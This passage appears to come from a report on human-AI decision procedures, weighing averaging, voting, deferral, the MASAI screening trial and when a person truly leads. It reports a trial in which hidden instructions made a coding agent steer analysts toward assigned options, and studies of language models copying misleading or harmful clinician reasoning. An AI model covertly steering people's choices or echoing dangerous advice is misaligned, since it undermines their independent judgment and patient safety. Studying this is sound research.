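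Let m be the spread of the machine's errors, h the spread of the human's errors, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. If the human's estimate gets weight w and the machine's gets 1 − w, the variance (squared spread) of the combined error is:

(1 − w)²m² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rmh

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

w = (m² − rmh) / (m² + h² − 2rmh)

and the error variance that remains is:

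m²h²(1 − r²) / (m² + h² − 2rmh)

With uncorrelated errors (r = 0), the examiner's weight is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or about 31 per cent. Combining the two estimates reduces the error variance from 1, for the software alone, to 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. If the software estimates 6 hours and the examiner estimates 3, the agency should use a combined estimate of about 5 hours.

The gain depends heavily on the correlation:

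| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the examiner | Change in error variance at the best weight | Change in error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | −31% | −19% |
| 0.3 | 23% | −13% | +4% |
| 0.6 | 7% | −0.7% | +26% |

When the correlation between human and software errors is 0.6, even the best weight on the human judgment reduces error by less than 1 per cent, and any weight above 14 per cent makes the combination less accurate than the software alone. A simple average, which agencies might prefer because it looks fair, is less accurate than the software alone once the correlation passes 0.25.

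The examiner's best weight falls to zero when r equals m / h, which is 0.67 here. Above that point the weight is negative, so the best estimate lies beyond the software's estimate, on the side away from the examiner's. Few agencies would trust their data enough to use a negative weight.

The formula also fits what happened in chess. If the software improves until its errors have a spread of half an hour and the examiner stays the same, the examiner's best weight falls from 31 to 10 per cent, even if their errors are uncorrelated. The correlation at which the examiner becomes useless also falls, from 0.67 to 0.33. A centaur that helps today may stop helping after a software update, unless the agency recalculates the weights.

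An agency can influence how correlated the examiner's errors are with the software's. An examiner who sees the software's estimate first will tend to move towards it, so the agency should collect the examiner's estimate before showing the software's. Software trained on past examiners' decisions will share their errors whichever estimate comes first. Giving the examiner a source that the software lacks, such as an interview, should lower the correlation.

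The calculation assumes that both estimates are right on average. If examiners consistently guess an hour too low, the agency has to correct for that before averaging. It also needs past cases with known answers to estimate m, h and r, but it often never learns the true answer for benefit claims.

### Expert judgment as an input to the model

A fixed weight treats every case alike, though an expert's judgment may help with some patients and not others. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues let an algorithm learn when to use the expert's judgment. This is the transplant model that Saghafian and Idan cite as a success for centaurs.

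The data came from 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona between 2015 and 2018. The task was to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge, as 23 per cent were. Dean and colleagues built three functions:

- **f(x)** is an ordinary machine-learning model, which predicts readmission from a patient's recorded features x, such as age, blood glucose and length of stay.
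- **l(x)** predicts what risk a human expert would assign to a patient with those features.
- **q(x, l(x))** is the centaur, a new machine-learning model that receives the same features and the predicted expert judgment as one more input.

To build l(x), Dean and colleagues surveyed 38 physicians and other clinicians with an average of 17 years' experience. The clinicians gave 125 assessments of 83 patients, choosing a risk band such as 10 to 20 per cent before they saw the algorithm's prediction. A simple linear formula reproduced their answers best. The researchers could then apply it to all 1,537 patients, including those the clinicians had not assessed.

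They measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted above one who was not. A coin toss scores 50 per cent. The formula for the experts' judgment scored 57.1 per cent, the best ordinary algorithm 84.0 and the centaur 86.4. The three made correct predictions 75.6, 86.8 and 88.1 per cent of the time. Predicting that nobody would be readmitted would have been right about 77 per cent of the time, so the experts' formula was hardly useful by itself.

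The improvement from such a weak judge agrees with the averaging formula, because the predictions of the experts' formula and the algorithm were almost uncorrelated (0.015). The algorithm relied heavily on swings in blood glucose during the hospital stay, while the experts looked more at average glucose and whether the patient had a history of diabetes. Dean and colleagues also prove that, with the best possible weights, a centaur of this kind has a squared error no larger than that of any fixed weighted average of f and l, because every such average is one of the functions the centaur could have learned.

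It is less clear that the improvement came from the experts' knowledge. The linear formula for their judgment uses six features, including age, body mass index and average glucose. The ordinary algorithm already had these, so the formula added no new facts about any patient. Dean and colleagues prove that an expert's judgment helps only to the extent that a model of the same form as f could not have reproduced it. The algorithm they used builds its predictions from many small yes-or-no splits, which are an inefficient way to approximate a straight line, so a ready-made linear summary may have helped. Another sensible summary of the same features might have helped as much.

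The test was also retrospective and used data from one hospital. Clinicians saw only the recorded features, so they could not use anything they might have noticed at the bedside. Dean and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which may have left out the most valuable information an expert could add.

Better prediction does not guarantee better care either. In a working paper with the same title, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues (2022) estimated that the centaur could reduce readmissions by 26.4 per cent. But in the later version, clinicians said that in 40 per cent of cases they would change nothing if they knew the patient was going to be readmitted.

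### Pooled votes

Averaging works for numbers, while for a diagnosis a team can take a majority vote, but adding voters does not always help. Suppose the claims agency's software is right on 80 per cent of claims and two examiners are each right on 70 per cent, with independent errors. A majority of the three is right 82.6 per cent of the time. In 1,000 claims, that is 26 more correct decisions than the software would make alone, and it requires 2,000 human readings. If the examiners are right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 74.4 per cent of the time, so the agency should use the software alone.

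Votes are more informative when there are many possible answers. When the software and one of the better examiners agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 90 per cent of the time, because if both err they must give the same wrong answer. If each question has ten equally tempting wrong answers, they will rarely make the same mistake, and an answer they agree on is right about 99 per cent of the time.

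A study of medical diagnoses found a benefit of this kind. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes how researchers analysed over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written case descriptions with known answers. The diagnoses came from medical professionals and five AI models. The researchers simulated groups of people, groups of AI models and mixed groups, and compared their collective answers.

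Groups of AI models did better on average than 85 per cent of the individual human diagnosticians. Groups that mixed people and AI models did better still. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved the group's answers, and so did adding a person to a group of AI models. Groups with several of each did best.

The researchers attribute this to people and AI models making different kinds of errors. When the models failed, people often knew the right diagnosis. A sixth model trained on similar text might have repeated the first five models' mistakes, but a physician was less likely to. The advantage was greatest on open-ended questions with many possible answers, as the arithmetic of voting would suggest.

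The members of these groups did not talk to each other. The researchers combined their answers afterwards, which kept the votes independent, but a real hospital team would have to preserve that independence deliberately. The cases were written summaries rather than patients, and a correct diagnosis does not ensure the right treatment. The Max Planck Society gives ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 as examples of the technology. Much stronger models have replaced them and, as in chess, the human votes may now add less.

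### Deferral: sending each case to the better judge

Averaging and voting use a person's time on every case, or at least on a sample large enough to train a model. Deferral saves time by dividing the cases between the software and human examiners. For each kind of case, the agency estimates how often the software and an examiner each err. It sends the case to an examiner if the expected reduction in errors is worth the examiner's time.

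Suppose 700 of the agency's 1,000 claims are straightforward, and the software errs on 2 per cent of them while examiners err on 10 per cent. The other 300 involve conflicting medical reports, and the software errs on 40 per cent of them while examiners err on 25 per cent. The software alone would make 134 errors, and examiners alone would make 145. If the software decides the straightforward claims and examiners decide the rest, the total falls to 89, and the examiners read only 300 claims.

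The software's uncertainty justifies deferring to examiners only if they are likely to be more accurate. If they also erred on 40 per cent of the conflicting files, sending them those files would take time without improving accuracy. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the model and the sorting rule together. Training can then prioritise the model's accuracy on the cases it will keep over its accuracy on the rest. The method requires past cases with both a human decision and a known outcome.

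The weak point is the sorting, because the 14 errors among the straightforward claims would go out without anyone seeing them. That number would rise if the software misjudged which claims were straightforward. Under an approval rule, an examiner would at least have been given those files to review, even if they caught few errors.

The largest test of a related rule was in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial is valuable partly because Vaccaro and colleagues found that very few experiments have divided the work between people and machines in advance.

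In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 per cent that scored 10. This is a cautious form of deferral, because the software never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

The software also helped radiologists read the images. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and the software marked suspicious areas when the score was 8 or above. They were told to look at the image first and turn on the marks at the end.

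| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The AI-supported group needed 44.2 per cent fewer readings, and radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms.

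The allocation rule saved work, but the scores and marks are a likelier cause of the extra cancers detected. Every woman in the standard group already had two readers, so removing the second reader for most women could hardly have raised detection by itself. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. This makes the two judgments somewhat less independent but makes better use of the software's information.

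The Korean AI-STREAM study supports this interpretation. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists in the study found 13.8 per cent more cancers with AI support, with one radiologist reading each image either way. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in the same review, detection stayed about level when AI replaced one of two radiologists. It was 4 per cent higher, with a margin of error that reached down to zero.

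Finding more cancers at screening is worthwhile only if it prevents harm later, so the main outcome of MASAI was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

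The trial was designed to show that AI support was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure. It showed that, but not that AI support was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the difference, 82 cases with AI support against 93 without, could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, did rise significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. This figure should be read with care because it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the rest would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help, but others may be overdiagnosis. Hernström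 and colleagues offer some reassurance, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

The result is still strong for a health service short of radiologists, because screening with 44 per cent fewer readings did no measurable harm and probably did some good. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using the method. The trial used one brand each of software and mammography machine, and its radiologists were mostly very experienced, so the same rule might perform differently elsewhere.

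### Who is in command of a centaur

Each of these procedures gives part of the decision in individual cases to whoever writes the rule. Cramton and Stephen chose their own working method and could drop it at any move. But at a claims agency that averaged estimates, managers would choose the weights, and an examiner would control only one of the two estimates.

Letting that examiner override the average would raise the weight of her judgment from 31 per cent to 100 per cent in every case where she felt strongly enough to step in. The agency would then have returned to an approval rule. An override makes more sense if she may use it only for information that the procedure never received, such as a hospital letter that arrived after both estimates.

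For the transplant model, researchers chose the inputs and the learning algorithm, and the algorithm set the weight of the experts' view. The surveyed clinicians took no part in later predictions. A physician treating a patient could still disregard the output, because it is only a forecast. Dean and colleagues simulated physicians making their own predictions after receiving the centaur's. The physicians' AUC was 73.5 per cent, up from 55.4 per cent without help but below the 83.6 per cent that the centaur reached alone on the same simulated sample.

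In the diagnosis study, researchers set the voting rule and applied it to existing answers, so nobody could override it. A hospital using the method would have to decide whether the physician in charge could reject the group's diagnosis. If not, an outvoted physician might have to treat a patient for a disease she did not believe the patient had.

In the MASAI trial, the designers set the score at which a mammogram got a second reader, but radiologists decided whom to recall. They could also refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them reviewed it together. The software flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 per cent, leaving about 400 women who were not recalled. The whole AI-supported group had only 82 interval cancers, so at least 318 of those 400 women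 had no cancer diagnosed before their next screening. Recalling everyone the software flagged would therefore have raised the number of false alarms by at least 40 per cent.

Departing from the machine thus seems to have helped in the Swedish trial and lowered accuracy in the transplant simulation. One difference is that the radiologists examined the image themselves, while the transplant clinicians had only the same table of recorded features as the algorithm. If that explains the contrast, the claims agency has more reason to let an examiner override the software after interviewing the claimant than after only reading the same file as the software.

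## Human-as-lead: what it takes for the person to be in charge

An examiner who has interviewed the claimant knows something that the software does not, but that alone does not put her in charge. She may sign the same form whether she leads the decision or merely approves it. Four working tests help to tell the difference:

- She sets the question and the criteria, within the law. If the file is all about past earnings and the claim turns on a recent injury, she can say so and start again.
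- She has a view of the case that does not come from the machine, because she judged it before seeing the score or has evidence of her own.
- She can redirect the work, for example by ordering a new medical report, and has enough time to do it.
- She can give the claimant reasons in her own words, including why the opposite decision would have been wrong.

Of the four tests, written reasons are the easiest for outsiders to check. They are also the easiest to supply afterwards, so a well-written refusal is weak evidence that the examiner passed the other tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two similar conditions for human control: the system's behaviour responds to a person's reasons, and an investigator can trace that behaviour to someone who understood it and could influence it.

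### Four hard cases

Suppose a clinician diagnoses a patient before reading the AI's opinion. She has framed the problem herself, and she can still order another test. She leads the decision as long as she has a reason for what she does next. If she replaces her diagnosis with the AI's only because it sounds more certain, the AI has in effect decided the case, even though she made her diagnosis first.

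A judge who sees a defendant's risk score before hearing the case may write ten pages of her own reasons for a sentence that the score led her to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes what they attend to and how confident they are. Expertise may not protect the judge. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared tools that recommend an answer with tools that help people test their own hypotheses. Over time, people who received recommendations changed how much evidence they required before deciding, and experts were as susceptible as novices.

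The judge also has testimony and legal argument that never went into the score, so she may well be leading. A court could find out by having her record a provisional sentence before she sees the score. If her final sentences regularly move towards the score and her written reasons never explain the move, the score is influencing her decisions more than readers of those reasons can tell.

A board that sets the threshold for refusing benefit claims but sees no cases has power over how many claimants the agency refuses. It leads the policy decision but not the decision about any individual claimant, because it hasn't seen her case and couldn't explain the result to her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this position "over the loop" and notes that it scales well but that harm to individuals comes to light late.

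A manager signs a report after choosing among three options that an AI drew up. He can give sincere reasons for his choice, but if he did not set the criteria or consider what other options there might have been, most of the decision was made before he began. He would be leading the decision if he had written down the criteria before seeing the options, could send the list back, and had time to wait for a better one.

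### When the machine chooses the options

The manager's position is becoming common as AI agents take over analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. Usage data seem to support this assumption. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

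However, a decision about how to do something can settle the result. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomised trial in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices about method:

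- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes before and after farms enrolled, or to compare farms directly with statistical adjustments
- whether to cover only the enrolled farms or the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

Each choice was between two defensible options. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. Whoever made these choices therefore had at least as much control over the outcome as the board did by setting the threshold.

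For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for it. The analysts, who did not know this, chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. That rate would result if the agent's preference settled 72 per cent of the choices and the analysts made the other 28 per cent independently, matching the coin in half of those.

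*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, reports that in 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who already had a position switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent favoured the other option.

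Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, some almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

A board that read only the analysts' reasons could not have told who had made the choices. However, the low rate of mentions does not prove that the analysts were deceiving themselves or anyone else. People who have to justify a statistical method naturally give arguments for it rather than say where they heard them, and Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants recalled most of their decisions accurately.

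The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Its assigned preference about the recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's assigned preferences predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

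The experiment favoured the agent in some ways. Hidden instructions made it take a side, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A benefit claims examiner with 20 years' experience might resist the agent's influence more often. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce that influence, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

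Agents also favour some options even without hidden instructions. KIberblick reports that an uninstructed agent picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If ten examiners at the claims agency consulted the same agent before forming a view, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent opinions.

The analysts in the trial served as chief analysts and had the authority to change any choice, but they had no view of their own on many of them. Their reasons looked adequate because the agent had supplied good ones. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests the stricter standard that analysts should be able to explain, before signing an analysis, why each choice fits the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An analyst who has heard the case for only one option will find the second part hard.

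### Who should go first

If people adopt an early machine opinion because they have no view of their own yet, the obvious remedy is for them to judge first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the physician judge first with having the AI go first. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases drawn from real patients, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with a clinician. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each answer came from.

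In one group, physicians first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its opinion, and kept or revised their answers. In the other group, physicians gave the AI the case at the start and wrote their answers with its help. In both groups, the system could set out the physician's and the AI's analyses side by side, show where they agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

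| | Clinician first, AI second | AI first, clinician second |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43 | 27 |
| Completed cases | 146 | 108 |
| Average score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| AI listed all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| AI listed all of the clinician's next steps | 52% | 24% |

*The last two rows come from a sample of 29 cases in each group.*

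Physicians averaged 75 per cent without AI, and the AI alone scored 87 per cent. In both orders, physicians with AI therefore did better than physicians alone (augmentation) but not better than the AI alone (synergy). The 75 per cent comes from the clinician-first group's first answers, so part of that group's rise to 82 per cent may be due to looking at the case a second time.

The overall difference of 3 points between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). As in the heart-sound trial, judging first did not improve accuracy.

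Physicians who went first may have clung to their own answers, but the AI may also have had less to offer them because it repeated so much of what they had written. When the AI went second, its output included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 sampled cases, compared with only one of 29 when it went first. Everett and colleagues note that the physician's answers sometimes influenced the model even when it had instructions to disregard them. A physician may therefore mistake the AI's output for an independent second opinion when it is partly a repetition of her own.

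Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined this copying on a larger scale. They ran 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 variants of eight language models. Each model received a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning that included the right diagnosis, and then with misleading reasoning that left it out. The instructions still told the model to do its own analysis.

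With the expert's reasoning, the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 93.5 per cent of runs, up from 65.8 per cent. Its list included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when it worked alone. With the misleading reasoning, its list included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often.

The larger gain does not mean that sharing one's reasoning is worthwhile. The expert had already listed the right diagnosis, so a model could improve its accuracy simply by repeating it, which would tell the expert nothing new. The loss affects clinicians who have missed the diagnosis and most need an independent opinion.

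GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points when given misleading reasoning, while versions of Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to death, while the Gemini version with the most reasoning repeated 11 per cent.

A model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. GPT-4o switched every time when it had the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched 97 per cent of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The clinician could therefore learn almost nothing from its agreement. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one about 27 per cent of the time, and from the right diagnosis to a wrong one 6 or 7 per cent of the time. Their agreement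 was informative because they were about four times as likely to switch when the clinician was right, but they usually stuck to their mistakes.

Going first thus keeps the person's judgment independent, but the model's answer can be less independent if the model sees that judgment before responding. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's opinion before showing it the clinician's reasoning, at least with models that copy heavily. They also tested adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. In the three models they tried, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes, though it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

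Whether the examiner or the software assesses the file first, the claims agency can keep either from influencing the other by withholding each one's answer from the other until both have finished.

### A human-led workflow for the claims agency

The agency could organise each claim in five steps:

1. **Independent judgment.** The examiner states the question, reads the evidence and interviews the claimant if necessary. She records a provisional decision, the facts it depends on and how sure she is. The computer keeps the software's opinion locked until she has done so.
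2. **Machine opinion.** The software receives the same evidence, including a transcript of the interview, but not her provisional decision. It produces a score and the best case for each outcome.
3. **Display of disagreements.** A screen shows where the two differ and what evidence each relies on. For example, the software may have counted a payment in March as wages, while the examiner learned in the interview that it was back pay for earlier work.
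4. **Final reasons.** The examiner decides, or orders more evidence and goes back a step. If she has changed her mind, she records which fact or argument changed it. "The score was high" does not count.
5. **Logging.** The agency stores the provisional decision, the score, the final decision and, when it becomes known, the right answer.

In about 10 per cent of the clinician-first cases in Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI failed to produce the joint analysis. The agency should therefore block a final decision until the examiner has seen the comparison.

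Whether the workflow improves accuracy depends on how the examiner handles disagreements with the software. Suppose her provisional decisions are right in 800 of 1,000 claims and the software's in 850, with independent errors. Then both are right in 680 claims, only the examiner in 120, only the software in 170 and neither in 30. They disagree on 290 claims. She gets 800 claims right if she always keeps her own view and 850 if she always defers to the software. To beat the software alone, she has to settle more than 170 of the 290 disagreements correctly, or about 59 per cent. If she settles 70 per cent correctly, she gets 883 claims right, and at 50 per cent she gets 825.

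The log would show whether she made each override after an interview or after reading only the file and, with enough cases, whether her overrides are better after an interview.

Appeals alone would give a distorted record of outcomes, because claimants contest wrongful refusals but few appeal against money they should not have received. The agency could also check a blind random sample of cases, as it would to test an approval rule. The sample should include cases where the examiner and the software agreed, since the 30 errors they share would never appear on the screen as disagreements.

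### What leading costs

Leading takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who went first took 57 seconds longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15 per cent, and statistically significant. At the claims agency the gap could be much wider. If approving a proposal takes 10 minutes and judging a claim independently takes 45, then 1,000 claims take 167 hours under an approval rule and 750 hours with examiners in the lead.

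An agency that has only 250 hours and tells examiners to lead every case gives them 15 minutes per claim. They will probably read the score first and work backwards from it. The agency would do better to have them lead only on the 300 claims with conflicting medical reports, which would take 225 hours. If the law lets software settle the rest, examiners could use the remaining 25 hours to decide 33 of the software-settled claims afresh as a check.

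*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals using the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less of it. Judging them only by how much they finished would therefore underrate them.

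A person can take the lead and still use AI. IT之家 reports that in the farming study, 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Only 11 analysts worked without AI, and 新智元 reports that they chose to, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The gap is still large, and a reviewer who worried only about the agent's influence on the four choices would overlook it.

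Much of the work in a human-led process is duplicated. In the example of 1,000 claims, the examiner and the software agree on 710, so the software's output doesn't change those decisions. Agreement does provide some assurance, because 96 per cent of the decisions they agree on are right, compared with 80 per cent of the examiner's decisions overall. It doesn't provide that assurance if either has copied the other.

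Perhaps the most serious problem is that people discard good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, a mistake that leads people to count shared evidence twice. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, hospitals should usually assign a case either to a radiologist or to the AI rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

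Doctors may discount an opinion because it comes from a machine. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equally informative rapid test.

These doctors seem to do the opposite of the analysts who followed a coin flip. One plausible explanation is that doctors already have established ways of judging a familiar condition, while the analysts often had no position and heard a fluent argument for one option. If so, having examiners judge first will give them a view to defend, making them less likely to follow the software when it is wrong but more likely to reject it when it is right. The agency can use its log to count how often each examiner abandoned a correct provisional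 decision after seeing the software's opinion, and how often she kept a wrong one when the software was right.

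## The argument from accuracy for letting the algorithm decide

If people often discard good advice, an organisation might get better results by letting the algorithm decide. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues made this argument for medicine in a 2026 essay in the journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They expect AI alone to do better than physicians who use AI in cognitive work such as diagnosis and choosing tests. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they think AI could be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030. Two of the four have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

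John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Whyte may be right about what patients want, but the argument is about results. In general form, it runs:

1. In many repeated decisions, algorithms predict outcomes at least as well as experts do.
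2. People who may override an algorithm that is better than they are make its decisions worse.
3. The outcome that the algorithm predicts is what the decision is for.
4. Therefore people should not have the last word in these decisions.

The conclusion also assumes that better outcomes matter more than anything else a person might provide, such as accountability for the result. Even if that assumption holds, the argument can fail, because each of the three premises is true in some settings and false in others.

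### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic comparison between experts and formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert combines the information about a case in their head, while in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines it. The formula's inputs can include human judgments, such as an interviewer's rating. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

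*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found the same pattern in a larger review of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest the two did about equally well, which still favours the formula if it costs less than an expert's time.

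Even simple formulas have two advantages over experts. They always give the same answer for the same facts, while an expert may judge the same file differently on different days. Statisticians also set a formula's weights using recorded outcomes, which experts often never learn. In Grove and colleagues' review, experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person. An interview may reveal a decisive fact, but it also gives the expert many impressions that predict nothing.

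Those formulas needed somebody to turn each case into numbers first, but language models can read the notes themselves. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model on 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. At three points in each case, the model and two attending (senior) physicians each read the records available so far and listed possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without being told which came from the model, and they could almost never tell. The table shows the share of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

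| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. By the time patients were admitted, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients out of 76. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so a repeat of the test today would probably show a larger lead for the AI.

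A better model would not make up for what a test on written records leaves out. The model had no direct view of a patient's distress or of any scans. Even when it worked "alone", it depended on the staff who had examined the patient and decided what to write down. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency staff often have to decide who needs treatment first, whom to admit and what to do immediately, rather than make an exact diagnosis. On a separate set of teaching cases, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

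In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study doesn't analyze which patients the model got wrong. A hospital would need to know this because, if the errors fell mostly on patients who spoke little English, it could send those patients to a physician and still use the model for everyone else.

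Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object more generally that statistics about a population cannot give a doctor the certainty needed about one patient. In their example, software detects 95 per cent of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of people without pneumonia. When it flags a patient, the doctor cannot tell whether the flag is correct.

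The doctor can still work out how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the software flags 95 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, a flagged patient has about a 51 per cent chance of being ill. The doctor's own diagnoses have an error rate too, so uncertainty about the individual is no reason to prefer the doctor. Dawes, Faust and Meehl answered a similar objection in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) by pointing out that someone who had to play Russian roulette just once would still choose a revolver with one bullet over a revolver with five.

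Toma and Yusupov make a stronger argument about patients who differ from those in the training data. They mention wrist X-ray software that can fail badly on children, whose bones have growth plates that adults' bones lack. A hospital can recognise such patients in advance and avoid using the software on them.

The premise is also about experts on average. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard found that an AI model ranked chest X-rays more accurately than 78 per cent of 227 radiologists. The other 22 per cent did at least as well.

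### What people add to a better algorithm

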